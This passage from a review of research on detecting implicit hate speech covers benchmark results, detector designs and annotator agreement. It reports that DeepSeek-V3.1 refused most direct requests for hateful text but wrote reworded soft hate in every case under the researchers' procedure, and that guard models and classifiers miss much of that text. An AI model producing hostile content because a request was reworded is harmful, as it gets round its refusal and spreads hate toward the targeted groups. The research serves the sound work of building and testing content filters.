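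SoftHateBench allows a closer comparison, because it pairs implicit texts with openly hostile ones. Su and colleagues started with 4,745 posts by people that were explicitly hateful or only thinly veiled. They then had DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, write three increasingly indirect versions of each:

- The basic version states only a shared belief and a claim about [group].
- The vague-group version replaces the group's name with an indirect reference.
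- The vague-hostility version turns the argument into a casual post that doesn't name the group and often begins with a disclaimer.

In one case, the original post threatened to burn a woman's headscarf. In the basic version, the writer says that public institutions often ban religious clothing and that several have rejected the headscarves [group] wear. In the vague-hostility version, the writer says they have nothing against anyone's beliefs but suggests that secular societies may have a reason for pushing back.

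DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 89% of direct requests for hateful text but none of the requests in the researchers' procedure. A model that refuses to write insults may therefore still write soft hate.

The researchers ran 12 detectors on all 18,980 texts. Every text counts as hateful, so the share a detector flags is its recall. The table gives the average recall for each type of detector, in per cent.

| Detector type | Original posts | Basic version | Vague group | Vague hostility |
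|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encoder classifiers (3) | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Guard models, 1 to 4 billion parameters (3) | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| LLM judges, 3 to 20 billion parameters (4) | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 mini as judges (2) | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| All 12 detectors | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

All four types did much worse on the rewritten texts, and the encoder classifiers failed almost completely. The encoder average includes one version of HateBERT that flagged none of the rewritten texts and only 25% of the original posts, so that version may have been unsuited to the task. Without it, the encoder average would still fall from 73.4% on the original posts to 10.2% on the vague-hostility version.

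GPT-5 mini did best on the vague-hostility version, catching 49.8%, while the smallest Llama Guard 3 model caught 0.6%. The three guard models tested, which are built for this kind of judgement, did worse on average than general-purpose LLMs with a short prompt. The prompt may have helped, because it listed "advocacy of exclusion" among the things to flag, which is close to a definition of soft hate.

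Oddly, Qwen3Guard caught more posts once the group's name was gone (70.8%) than it did among the original posts (57.9%) or the basic versions (27.7%). The model labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Its recall depends heavily on whether "controversial" counts as a detection, and Su and colleagues don't say whether they counted it. Either choice could change its overall scores, but neither obviously explains why hiding the group's name would help so much. Until someone repeats the test, this result is weak evidence that guard models are good at recognising coded references.

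### How much of the drop is real

Su and colleagues selected their texts in a way that exaggerates the gap between the original posts and the rewritten ones. They began with 35,084 hateful posts and kept only the ones that at least eight of 11 detectors flagged, which was fewer than half. The original posts in the benchmark are therefore easy to detect. Six of the 11 screening detectors also appear to be among the 12 in the main test. The average recall of 76.8% on the original posts is therefore higher than these 12 detectors would have achieved on the full set.

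The researchers selected the rewritten texts in the opposite way, using two encoder classifiers to discard versions flagged as hateful. This makes sense if the aim is to collect texts that look harmless, and neither classifier was in the main test. But classifiers of the same kind tend to miss the same texts, so this filtering probably made the results of the encoders in the main test look worse.

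Also, some of the rewritten texts may not be hateful. Three trained annotators judged whether a reader could infer a hostile position from each of 500 examples per version. By majority vote, they decided that a reader could do so for 85% of the basic versions but only 64% of the vague-hostility ones. A detector that labels one of the remaining 36% as not hateful may be right, but it is still marked wrong.

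One way to allow for this is to assume that the detectors flagged only texts that the annotators would accept as hateful. Dividing the average recall by the share of accepted texts then gives the highest recall the detectors could have had on hateful texts alone.

| Version | Average recall | Accepted by annotators | Highest possible recall on accepted texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic | 43.5% | 85% | 51% |
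| Vague group | 32.9% | 76% | 43% |
| Vague hostility | 21.2% | 64% | 33% |

Even under this generous assumption, the average detector missed about half of the basic versions and two-thirds of the vague-hostility ones. The correction matters more for GPT-5 mini, whose recall on the hardest version could be as high as 78%, though it is probably lower. At 78%, it would be a useful detector of soft hate.

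The definition of hate speech also complicates these results. SoftHateBench covers the working class, the elite and political groups, which many definitions leave out, and detectors did worst on politics and social class. GPT-5 mini caught 85% of the basic versions about gay and lesbian people but only 20% of those about the elite, of which there were few. Sceptical remarks about powerful people are often ordinary political speech, so a filter that lets most of them through may be working as intended.

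The benchmark's artificial texts seem to resemble real soft hate in style, whatever their other faults. When the annotators looked at 155 real examples from X mixed with 155 from the benchmark, they correctly told them apart only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Did the detectors flag too little or too much?

SoftHateBench's main test has no harmless texts, so a program that called every text hateful would score 100%. This makes it hard to compare detectors. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, caught 73.5% of the basic versions, twice as many as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. Gemma may be better at recognising soft hate, or it may just flag more texts of every kind. Su and colleagues suggest that general-purpose reasoning isn't enough to detect soft hate, because GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before answering, caught fewer texts than Gemma. But without harmless texts, the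 test can't show whether GPT-OSS-20B is worse at recognising soft hate or just flags fewer texts overall.

A smaller test in the paper's appendix does include harmless texts. The researchers reversed hostile conclusions, for example from restricting [group] to welcoming them, and generated arguments for the new conclusions in the same way. They then tested three LLMs on a mix of hostile and harmless texts. GPT-5 mini classified 72.6% of them correctly, DeepSeek-V3.1 62.3% and GPT-OSS-20B 55.1%. All three had scored above 92% on HateCheck, the test suite of short artificial sentences.

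These accuracies make it possible to estimate how often each model flagged harmless text. If hostile and harmless texts are equally common,

false positive rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

The recall figures from the vague-hostility version give the following results:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 72.6% | 49.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.3% | 24.6% | 0.0% |
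| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.1% | 10.7% | 0.5% |

The calculation assumes that the hostile texts in the mixture were vague-hostility ones. This is very likely, because the same rates also reproduce the F1 scores that Su and colleagues report for all three models. These LLMs erred heavily on the side of letting text through. An operator could probably give them a stricter prompt without causing too many false alarms, since they raised so few.

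However, the harmless texts were fairly easy to classify. An argument for welcoming [group], for example, is unlikely to look hateful. A news report about crime in a neighbourhood where many [group] live, or a serious argument for lower immigration, would be harder to tell apart from soft hate. A filter that has to make these distinctions will probably raise more false alarms than the table suggests. There are no results on harmless texts for the other nine detectors, including Gemma.

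The choice of detectors also limits the results. Nine of the 12 have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of a 2025 model. DeepSeek-V3.1 is large, but it also wrote the texts. A model that agrees to write something may be less likely to classify it as hateful, so DeepSeek-V3.1's score may be unusually low. Stronger models now exist and could do considerably better. Su and colleagues have published their dataset, so testing those models would be simple, though the dataset should first include harmless texts that are difficult to classify.

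### Supplying the missing premise

Su and colleagues also tried to find out why detectors fail on soft hate. They gave three small LLMs the same texts again, this time with the unstated premise added, such as "[group] harm our community". In a further round, they added the general rule that leads from the premise to the hostile conclusion. Recall rose for all three models on all three versions. Qwen3-4B's recall on the vague-hostility version rose from 23.0% to 92.4% with the premise and to 94.2% with both the premise and the rule.

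The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hate but fail to work out the missing steps. A simpler explanation is that the premise is itself hateful. The statement that [group] harm the community is a hostile generalisation, and a model could flag it without reading the rest of the text. With the premise added, Qwen3-4B's recall was almost the same as its 93.5% recall on the original posts, as one would expect if the premise had turned soft hate back into open hostility.

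The premise also identifies the target group, which the vague-hostility version never names and the annotators could identify in only 68% of cases. Part of the improvement may therefore come from knowing the target rather than from help with the reasoning.

The experiment also doesn't show that the models failed to infer the premise. A model could correctly infer what a post implies and still label it safe because the post itself breaks no rule in the prompt. That error would call for a clearer rule about implied hostility, whereas fixing a model that missed the implication would require improving its inference.

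A few more test conditions would distinguish between these explanations. The researchers could show the models the premise without the post, or the post with only the group's name added. They could also attach the premise to a harmless text that quotes it to refute it, and check whether the models flag that too. The most useful test would be to have each model write out what a post implies before judging it, because a deployed filter isn't given the premise.

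## Experiments in building detectors for metaphor, irony and coded reference

Researchers have tried to improve the detection of implicit hate by changing the training examples, the loss function, the information the model receives, and which model examines which text. Most of these changes add only a few points of F1. The largest gain on unfamiliar data came from a simpler change, replacing BERT with a much larger model.

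### How rare implicit examples are

Most hate speech datasets contain little implicit hate because researchers usually find posts by searching for negative words. Ocampo and colleagues looked for datasets that should contain more of it, such as collections of posts from a white supremacist forum or of examples that people or language models wrote for the dataset. They labelled the hateful messages from seven datasets as explicit or implicit and combined all the messages into one dataset, ISHate. Of its 29,116 messages, 11,247 are hateful, and only 1,238 of those are implicitly hateful.

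| Source | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit share of hate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HatEval (tweets) | 3,107 | 110 | 3% |
| YouTube comments | 1,747 | 109 | 6% |
| Multi-Target CONAN (written by a model, reviewed by experts) | 3,344 | 295 | 8% |
| White supremacist forum | 987 | 173 | 15% |
| CONAN (written by people for research) | 324 | 81 | 20% |
| ToxiGen (written by GPT-3) | 183 | 170 | 48% |
| Latent Hatred (tweets) | 317 | 300 | 49% |

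Ocampo and colleagues took only messages that ToxiGen and Latent Hatred already labelled as implicit hate, yet their annotators judged about half of them explicit. The annotators agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the discrepancy probably arises because research teams define implicit hate differently. Most of the detectors below were trained or tested on Latent Hatred, so their results for "implicit" hate partly reflect explicit hate.

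Ocampo and colleagues also labelled messages as subtle when their phrasing, such as a negation or a conditional, made the hostility hard to identify. A message can be both explicit and subtle if it includes a slur in a long remark about something else. Only 260 messages were subtle, about 2% of the hateful ones.

ISHate has so few examples of implicit hate that missing them lowers a classifier's overall scores only a little. A classifier that missed all 1,238 but labelled every other message correctly would have 96% accuracy and 89% recall. The classifiers that Ocampo and colleagues trained did satisfactorily on explicit hate but failed on implicit and subtle hate.

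### Learning from near misses

One way to make better use of existing examples is contrastive learning, which adds a training loss that pushes apart similar sentences with opposite labels. An encoder classifier usually learns by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the right label. Cross-entropy treats each text separately, so it doesn't directly push such pairs apart.

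Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, developed a version called LAHN, which handles each training text as follows:

1. The encoder turns the text, called the anchor, into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning).
2. A slowly updated copy of the encoder produces a second vector for the same text. This vector, the positive, differs slightly because the network randomly switches off some of its units on each pass. Swapping in synonyms would be a more obvious way to get a variant, but it could change whether the text is hateful.
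3. The program looks through a queue of vectors from recent training texts and keeps those whose label is the opposite of the anchor's.
4. It ranks these by how similar they are to the anchor, multiplied by the probability that the copy would give them the anchor's label. The top 16, 32 or 64 become the "hard negatives".

The contrastive loss for one anchor is

L_contrast = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) ) ]

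where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and its positive, sⱼ is the similarity between the anchor and the j-th hard negative, and τ is a small constant called the temperature. The loss is low when the anchor is close to its positive and far from every negative. The full training loss is 0.9 × L_contrast + 0.1 × L_cross-entropy.

Suppose the anchor is "[group] are mushrooming", its similarity to the positive is 0.9, and τ is 0.1. A harmless sentence about late trains might have a similarity of 0.1 to the anchor. If it is the only negative, the loss is about 0.0003, so the model learns almost nothing. If the negative is instead "[group] are opening coffee shops", the similarity might be 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.31, roughly a thousand times larger. Choosing hard negatives therefore concentrates the training on harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones.

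Other researchers have changed the encoder instead. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) used recent embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. Developers build many of these models from LLMs and train them contrastively on large general collections of text. The researchers put a short instruction before each tweet, fed the model's vector for the combined text into a small two-layer network, and trained the whole system on labelled examples.

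The table gives macro-averaged F1, in per cent, for detectors trained on Latent Hatred and tested on four datasets. Social Bias Frames contains social media posts, and DynaHate contains posts that people wrote to fool a classifier.

| Detector | Latent Hatred | Social Bias Frames | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, cross-entropy only | 77.5 | 57.1 | 53.7 | 60.8 |
| BERT, LAHN | 78.4 | 62.8 | 57.8 | 63.2 |
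| RoBERTa, cross-entropy only | 80.0 | 55.0 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| RoBERTa, LAHN | 80.1 | 60.6 | 48.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B (ordinary LLM) | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| Stella (embedding model, 1.5 billion parameters) | 79.7 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 80.2 |
| NV-Embed (embedding model, 7 billion parameters) | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

LAHN barely helped on the dataset used for training but added one to six points on the others, as one would hope from a method meant to stop the model relying on particular words. The scores on new data are still poor, given that random guessing would score about 50.

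In Latent Hatred, ElSherief and colleagues paired hateful tweets with written statements of what they imply. Kim and colleagues used these statements as positives, which raised RoBERTa's average over the four datasets by 1.4 points but lowered BERT's by 0.6, so using the statements had no consistent effect.

NV-Embed's result on ToxiGen is the most encouraging for filtering generated text. Trained only on tweets, it scored 84.8, about two points below the 86.7 it reached when trained on ToxiGen. Training on tweets instead of the target dataset lowered its scores much more on human-written text, by about 10 points on Social Bias Frames and 18 on DynaHate. ToxiGen's GPT-3 statements may be easier to classify because each is about one named group, while DynaHate's writers were trying to mislead a model.

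Cheremetiev and colleagues report that NV-Embed beat LAHN by 20 points on ToxiGen, but they took LAHN's score from the earlier paper, and the two teams may have tested on different ToxiGen statements. Their comparison with Qwen3-8B is safer because they ran both models on the same texts. Qwen3-8B is slightly larger than NV-Embed but scored 13 points lower, so size alone can't explain NV-Embed's advantage. NV-Embed's contrastive training probably helped, though the two models also had different training settings. They found no mention of the test datasets in the embedding models' documentation, so deliberate training on those datasets is unlikely, but the training data may still have included copies collected from the web.

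Training the whole model matters most on new data. Freezing NV-Embed and training only the small network on top lowered its score by 1.4 points on Latent Hatred and 8.3 on ToxiGen.

NV-Embed tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people, and it missed hateful tweets that require background knowledge, such as what the "alt-right" is. The sentence "[group] are stupid" received a hate probability between 0.53 and 0.69 for the five groups tried, while "They are stupid" received 0.41. That lower score is reasonable when nobody knows who "they" are, but it could be a miss if the conversation has already named the group.

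NV-Embed also flagged 14% of the harmless tweets in Latent Hatred. If only 1% of a chatbot's outputs were hateful and the detector made errors at the same rates, about 5% of its flags would be correct. The real figure should be higher, because Latent Hatred's harmless tweets come from hate groups' accounts and are unusually hard to tell from hateful ones.

### Adding background and naming the code

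If a detector misses a reference because it lacks background knowledge, another model could supply that knowledge. Brook and Markov had Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short, neutral explanation of each tweet in Latent Hatred, covering the people and events mentioned and any implied meaning. The prompt didn't mention hate speech, to avoid hinting at the label. Explanations averaged 78 tokens and tweets 17, so the researchers tried several ways of combining them to keep the explanation from outweighing the tweet.

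| Input to the classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|
| Tweet only | 0.72 |
| Explanation appended to the tweet, then encoded together | 0.73 |
| Tweet and explanation encoded separately, then joined | 0.75 |
| Explanation merged with the tweet inside the encoder | 0.71 |
| Tweet rewritten by Gemini to include the explanation | 0.71 |
| No classifier: Gemini judges the tweet itself | 0.70 |

Keeping the tweet and explanation separate worked best, but it scored only one point higher than an older method that looks up the tweet's words in a database of general knowledge. Gemini's explanations helped the classifier more than Gemini's verdicts did. This may be due as much to the dataset as to Gemini, since a trained classifier can learn these particular annotators' labeling standards.

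The explanations also caused new errors. The best version missed 158 hateful tweets (about 3.6% of the test set) that the tweet-only classifier had caught. Many were short and openly hostile, and a long neutral explanation made them look like descriptions. The best version also wrongly flagged 187 harmless tweets that the tweet-only classifier had passed. One warned people that joining a far-right movement would ruin their lives. The explanation described the movement's hateful ideology, and the classifier apparently attributed that ideology to the writer.

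Cheremetiev and colleagues found an even smaller benefit. They added explanations from a version of Llama 2 to BERTweet, a BERT model for tweets, and its macro-averaged F1 rose from 77.1 to 77.3. A more elaborate way of weighting the tweet, the explanation and an emotion score raised it to 77.8. Llama 2 is older than Gemini 2.0, so its explanations may have been worse. Brook and Markov also used an encoder that they had not trained for the task, which left more room for improvement. NV-Embed reached 81.2 on much the same tweets without explanations. An operator able to run an LLM on every text would probably gain more from a better embedding model than from added explanations.

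A more general way to help the model is to tell it how people hide hateful meanings. Wei and colleagues told it about the six rhetorical devices in their typology, such as pun and abbreviation. To choose the six, they started with 43 devices from Chinese rhetoric and internet slang, dropped those that overlapped or had no English counterpart, and had people classify 200 posts. The six covered about 80% of the posts.

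Researchers tested whether three LLMs could detect implicit hate in Chinese posts and two English collections, Latent Hatred and ISHate, when given a list of devices such as metaphor and irony. In one method, they put the list in the prompt, with some combination of names, encyclopedia definitions and examples, and asked the model whether the text was implicit hate. In the other, they trained a logistic regression on the numbers the LLM computes internally while processing the list and the text.

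Listing the devices in the prompt lowered F1 on the Chinese posts in 19 of 21 tests (three models with seven combinations each). But the prompted models were too weak for these tests to show much about whether listing the devices helps. The best, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had an F1 of 0.66 without the list. Half the Chinese posts are hateful, so a program that flagged every post would score 0.67.

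The second method worked better. With the same Llama 2 model, logistic regression reached 0.77 without a list of devices, and the best version with the devices reached 0.81. Wei and colleagues conclude that the devices help, which seems right, but 0.81 is the best of 21 versions. The average version gained only 1.3 points, compared with 10 points from training a classifier on labelled posts. Gains on English tweets were larger, up to 7.5 points for a smaller Llama 2 model.

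Some of the remaining errors came from the list itself. In one harmless post, the model treated a Chinese abbreviation as coded hate, though it means roughly "laughing to death". A model can learn from a list of devices that abbreviations can hide hate, but not what a particular abbreviation means. A glossary of known codes would be more useful for that, as long as someone keeps it current.

### Scoring metaphors

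Metaphor is easier to isolate than hate in general, because a researcher can list the comparisons that matter. Mendelsohn and Budak chose seven used about immigrants: animals, vermin, parasites, physical pressure, water, commodities and war. For each tweet they calculated a separate score for each comparison, by adding two parts:

score = m / ln(w + 1) + cos(tweet, concept)

In the first part, m is the number of expressions in the tweet that an LLM assigns to the comparison, and w is the number of words. The logarithm makes one metaphor count for less in a long tweet, though not in proportion to length. "[group] are flooding into the country" has six words and one water metaphor, so this part is 1 / ln 7, or 0.51. With one metaphor in a 40-word tweet, it would be 0.27.

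The second part uses an encoder to measure how similar the whole tweet is to a set of sample sentences for the comparison. Mendelsohn and Budak wrote 104 such sentences, between 8 and 22 per comparison. This part can detect a water metaphor even if the tweet has no obvious water word. If the flooding sentence had a similarity of 0.40, its total score for water would be 0.91.

To check the scores, the researchers had people judge 1,600 tweets, with about eight judgements per tweet. They then calculated the AUC for separating the tweets that people considered metaphorical from the rest. They repeated this with different thresholds for how many annotators had to agree that a tweet was metaphorical.

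| Method | At least 30% of annotators | At least 70% of annotators |
|---|---:|---:|
| Similarity only | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o word count only | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o word count plus similarity | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4-Turbo word count plus similarity | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 word count plus similarity | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Adding similarity improved the scores of every LLM, including the two strongest. Scores were also much better for metaphors that most annotators recognised, so many of the errors are on tweets that people also disagree about. The prompt had a large effect on the scores. The GPT models in the table received a definition of metaphor and a description of each comparison, but the same prompt reduced Llama 3.1's word-count score to chance level (0.51), so the table shows its results with a simpler prompt.

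The method's main weakness as a hate filter is that it measures metaphor, not hostility. Mendelsohn and Budak read the 25 highest-scoring tweets by liberal authors for each comparison. Some repeated a metaphor such as "wave" without apparent malice. Others complained that the authorities treat migrants like animals, quoted a politician's vermin metaphor to condemn it, or applied the metaphor to a political opponent. A filter that blocked high scores would block many of these. The score is better suited to choosing texts for a second check. Unlike the word lists discussed earlier, it can find new wordings of a known metaphor, but it can't find a comparison outside the seven unless someone adds it.

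### Sending hard cases to a slower model

Running an LLM on every text costs money and time, so Wang and colleagues built a system called FAID that reserves it for difficult texts. A small BERT model, trained on just five examples of each category, sorts comments into their three categories, according to what a judge needs to know:

- Comments that the wording settles go to another small BERT model, which takes about 0.04 seconds.
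- Comments that refer to an event or person go to an LLM, which explains the reference. A BERT model then classifies the comment and the explanation together.
- Comments that depend on the situation go to an LLM with a "playbook", a set of written rules for guessing the missing context. During training, a group of LLM agents revises the playbook after each example, checks the changes, and tries the example again.

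FAID had the highest accuracy of the methods compared on all four test datasets, two English and two Chinese. On Social Bias Frames it scored 82.3%, compared with 79.6% for DuPL, a system in which LLM agents argue about possible hateful elements, and 75.4% for GPT-4 alone. FAID also needed fewer LLM calls per comment than DuPL, about 0.7 instead of 2.5, and took an average of 1.8 seconds instead of 6.4. But on two of the datasets other methods had a higher F1 for hate, in one case by eight points.

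Routing saved money but didn't always send comments to the most accurate method. When Wang and colleagues sent the supposedly easy comments to the LLM with the playbook, accuracy rose on three of the four datasets, for example from 81.6% to 88.8% on Social Bias Frames. On the fourth it fell from 89.8% to 76.3%. An operator who cared only about accuracy would often do better to send every comment to the LLM with the playbook.

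Better sorting of comments wouldn't help FAID much either. Replacing its router's categories with ones assigned by people raised overall accuracy by less than one point on both English datasets and by three points on one of the Chinese datasets. Most of the remaining errors therefore come from the detectors that receive the comments. For example, FAID labelled as harmless a remark that a woman promoted quickly must know how to communicate with male bosses. Wang and colleagues attribute this mistake to the positive words about her career.

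FAID's results for comments about an event or person also need some caution. That part of the system labels the test comments itself, trains on the labels that its successive models agree on, and then classifies the same comments. It doesn't use the true labels, but it adapts to the test set. A filter that must classify a chatbot's answer immediately has no such batch to learn from. Wang and colleagues didn't train FAID on one dataset and test it on another, so its performance on new data is unknown.

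For a remark like the one about a "brave" outfit, the playbook can only help the LLM judge estimate which situation is most likely. A chatbot operator can instead give the judge the user's prompt, which seems more promising.

### Training on 36 datasets at once

Training a detector on many datasets should make it less tied to the quirks of any one. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) merged 36 English hate speech datasets into about 650,000 examples. They wrote each example as an instruction, such as a text followed by the question of whether it is hateful, paired with an answer. This let them keep each dataset's labels, whereas earlier mergers had reduced all labels to hateful or not hateful. They then trained Qwen3-4B, an LLM with 4 billion parameters, on these examples and named the result HIPPO.

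On 17 tasks from nine of the datasets, HIPPO averaged 70.3, compared with 68.0 for separate models trained for each dataset, 68.5 for the best published systems, and 55.3 for GPT-5 mini, which was given only a prompt. A single small model can therefore replace a collection of specialised ones. A version with 32 billion parameters scored only slightly higher, at 71.7.

The more useful test for a new deployment left out one dataset at a time. Training on all the other datasets raised Qwen3-4B's average score on the one left out from 50.4 to 56.4. So 14 of the 20 points that HIPPO gained depended on having training examples from the same dataset. On 6 of the 17 tasks, training on the other datasets made the model worse.

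Edman and colleagues suspect that differences in labelling and collection explain some of these failures. Three of the six tasks ask whether an insult has a specific target. In one dataset about half the examples have a target, but in the other two at least 85% do. A model trained on either of those two would tend to predict a target too often. GPT-5 mini's low average may have a similar explanation, because the model was not told how each dataset's annotators used their labels.

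HIPPO's results provide little evidence about implicit hate. Latent Hatred supplied only about 1% of the training examples and none of the test tasks. The test scores combine explicit and implicit hate, and also cover tasks such as rewriting rude comments politely.

### Judging against a written policy

A filter for a chatbot should follow the operator's rules, which may differ from any dataset's labels. Some newer guard models take those rules as input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes the operator's written policy and the text to judge, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The operator can read the reasoning to see whether the model misinterpreted the text or the rule, and can then edit the policy.

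This design suits implicit hate fairly well, because a policy can state that an implied claim counts. But the model may reason and still miss the implication. The ordinary GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers, yet it caught only about a tenth of the most indirect texts in SoftHateBench. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training its gpt-oss models, which may have improved on that result. An operator can check by running gpt-oss-safeguard on the same texts, once with a policy that mentions implied claims and once with a policy that doesn't.

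Most of the evidence for the other methods comes from text that people wrote. LAHN and the embedding models have separate results on generated statements, all from GPT-3. Wei and colleagues tested on ISHate, which includes some generated messages, but don't report a separate score for those. Brook and Markov used tweets and internet memes, Mendelsohn and Budak used tweets, and the tests of FAID and HIPPO used existing datasets of online comments.

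The methods could do better on a current chatbot's output because chatbots usually write full sentences and explain their references, which should make background knowledge less important. They could also do worse, because chatbots tend to be polite and may use fewer disparaging words for an encoder to detect.

### One output through a full pipeline

The methods can work together. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short speech for a residents' meeting, and the draft includes the sentence "[group] keep pouring into our valley, and the levees won't hold forever." No word in it is on the keyword list, but a fast classifier gives it a middling score, so the system sends it for closer examination.

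The detector has to identify the target, which is easy here because the sentence names [group], an ethnic group. If the sentence used "they" instead, the detector would have to look for the target in the rest of the speech or in the user's request. NV-Embed's low score for "They are stupid" shows why a detector shouldn't skip this step.

Both "pouring" and "levees" belong to the water metaphor, so the word part of Mendelsohn and Budak's score is 2 / ln 13, or 0.78. An LLM then restates the implied claim in plain words. One reading is that many people are arriving and the valley's services can't cope. A stronger reading is that [group] are a destructive force and someone must keep them out. The word "levees" favours the stronger reading, because people build levees to protect against disasters. The program should record both readings and the words that support each.

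This step compares the claim with the policy, which we assume forbids presenting a protected group as a threat in the text's own voice but allows quotation, criticism and factual claims about housing or services. Only the stronger reading breaks the rule. The quotation exception doesn't apply because the sentence isn't a quotation.

The stronger reading is more likely, so the chatbot shouldn't output the sentence as it is. Blocking the whole speech would be excessive, though, since the user may have a legitimate concern about services. The chatbot can instead rewrite the sentence without the metaphor, for example by saying that the school is full and the council should pay for more classrooms. A social network can't rewrite a user's post, so it has to leave the post up, remove it, or pass it to a moderator.

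The same steps should let similar harmless sentences through:

| Text | Implied claim about [group] | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "[group] keep pouring into our valley, and the levees won't hold forever." | They are a destructive force. | Rewrite |
| "[group] families fled the valley when the levees broke." | None; the flood is real. | Allow |
| "The mayor said [group] were 'pouring in', which is no way to talk about families." | The writer rejects the metaphor. | Allow |

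All three sentences name the group and use water words, so a keyword pattern would probably flag them all. The second step separates them, but is also the most likely to go wrong. In SoftHateBench, adding the unstated premise to a text made small LLMs far more likely to flag it, but the premise was itself hostile. A model that over-interprets the sentence about the families who fled could write a hostile claim that the sentence doesn't imply, and the next step would then correctly find that the claim breaks the policy. Brook and Markov's classifier made much the same mistake with the warning about a far-right movement, and LLM judges can over-flag harmless text even without such a prompt.

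Errors also add up across the steps. If finding the target, restating the claim and applying the policy each succeed 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three succeed only 73% of the time. An operator should therefore test each step separately and include plenty of harmless texts when testing the restatement.

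## How far people agree on implicit hate, and the cost of false alarms

Most of the scores in the preceding sections measure how well a detector's output matches human labels, so they are only as reliable as those labels. People often disagree about whether a text is hateful, and their beliefs explain part of the disagreement. Detectors also flag harmless text, and when hate is rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the correct flags.

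### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 texts. Each calls 7 of them hateful, but they agree on only 3 of those. Both call 89 texts harmless, so they give the same answer 92% of the time. That sounds good, but two people who each flagged 7 texts at random would agree about 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.39

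If each annotator had called 50 texts hateful and they had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the first example, it is also about 0.39. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable.

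Hate speech labels often fall well short of that. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), annotators labelled social media posts about US elections. They agreed on the hate speech label 91% of the time, but average kappa was 0.32 and alpha was 0.18. These measures are arguably harsh when hate is rare, because most of the agreement is about harmless texts and chance accounts for nearly all of it. But recall depends on the hateful texts, and in the example the annotators agreed on only 3 of the 11 texts that either flagged.

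People still disagree when they are given a definition of hate speech. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), 56 people judged tweets about the European refugee crisis, some using Twitter's definition of hateful conduct and others their own opinion. Agreement was low, with alpha between 0.18 and 0.29. Training seems to help more. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had three trained native speakers apply Twitter's policy to each of 540,000 tweets, and agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.50.

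Label errors distort test results most when hate is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are hateful, and annotators find all 10 but also mislabel 1% of the harmless ones. The test set then has about 20 texts labeled hateful, and a perfect detector appears to have a recall of only about 50%. To reduce such errors, the Twitter study's first author reviewed every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the final labels for those tweets depend on one person's judgment.

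### Is implicit hate harder to agree on?

People can be expected to agree less about implicit hate than about explicit hate. *ConvAbuse* (2021), a study of abuse aimed at conversational AI systems, explains that annotators have to infer tone and intention from punctuation or context, and some then see no abuse. ElSherief and colleagues asked three crowd workers to sort each tweet into explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, and all three agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets. The researchers had already screened out openly hateful tweets, so most of the disagreement was probably about implicit hate. Their trained research assistants agreed moderately well on the type of implicit hate, with a kappa of 0.61 that later fell to 0.55.

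Few studies directly compare how often people agree on implicit and explicit hate. In one that does, *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (Botelho, Vidgen and Hale, 2021), annotators labelled 5,000 tweets containing both text and an image, and unexpectedly agreed more often on implicit hate than on explicit hate. The researchers suggest this is because their instructions explained implicit hate at greater length, and because slurs are hard to judge when the annotator can't tell whether the writer belongs to the targeted group and is reclaiming the word.

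If the first explanation is right, better instructions could improve agreement, but agreement was poor for both kinds of hate. Before an expert settled the disputes, annotators agreed on 29% of the hateful tweets and 69% of the neutral ones, even though each had at least four weeks of training. All the detectors in the study also did worse on tweets the annotators had disagreed on.

Annotators disagree about whether a post is offensive at all, as well as about how severe it is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators labelled posts hateful, offensive or neither. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 57% of the disputed test posts, at least one annotator saw nothing offensive, although the paper locates the problem mainly at the boundary between hateful and offensive. The other 43% split annotators only between those two labels.

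### How annotators' beliefs affect their labels

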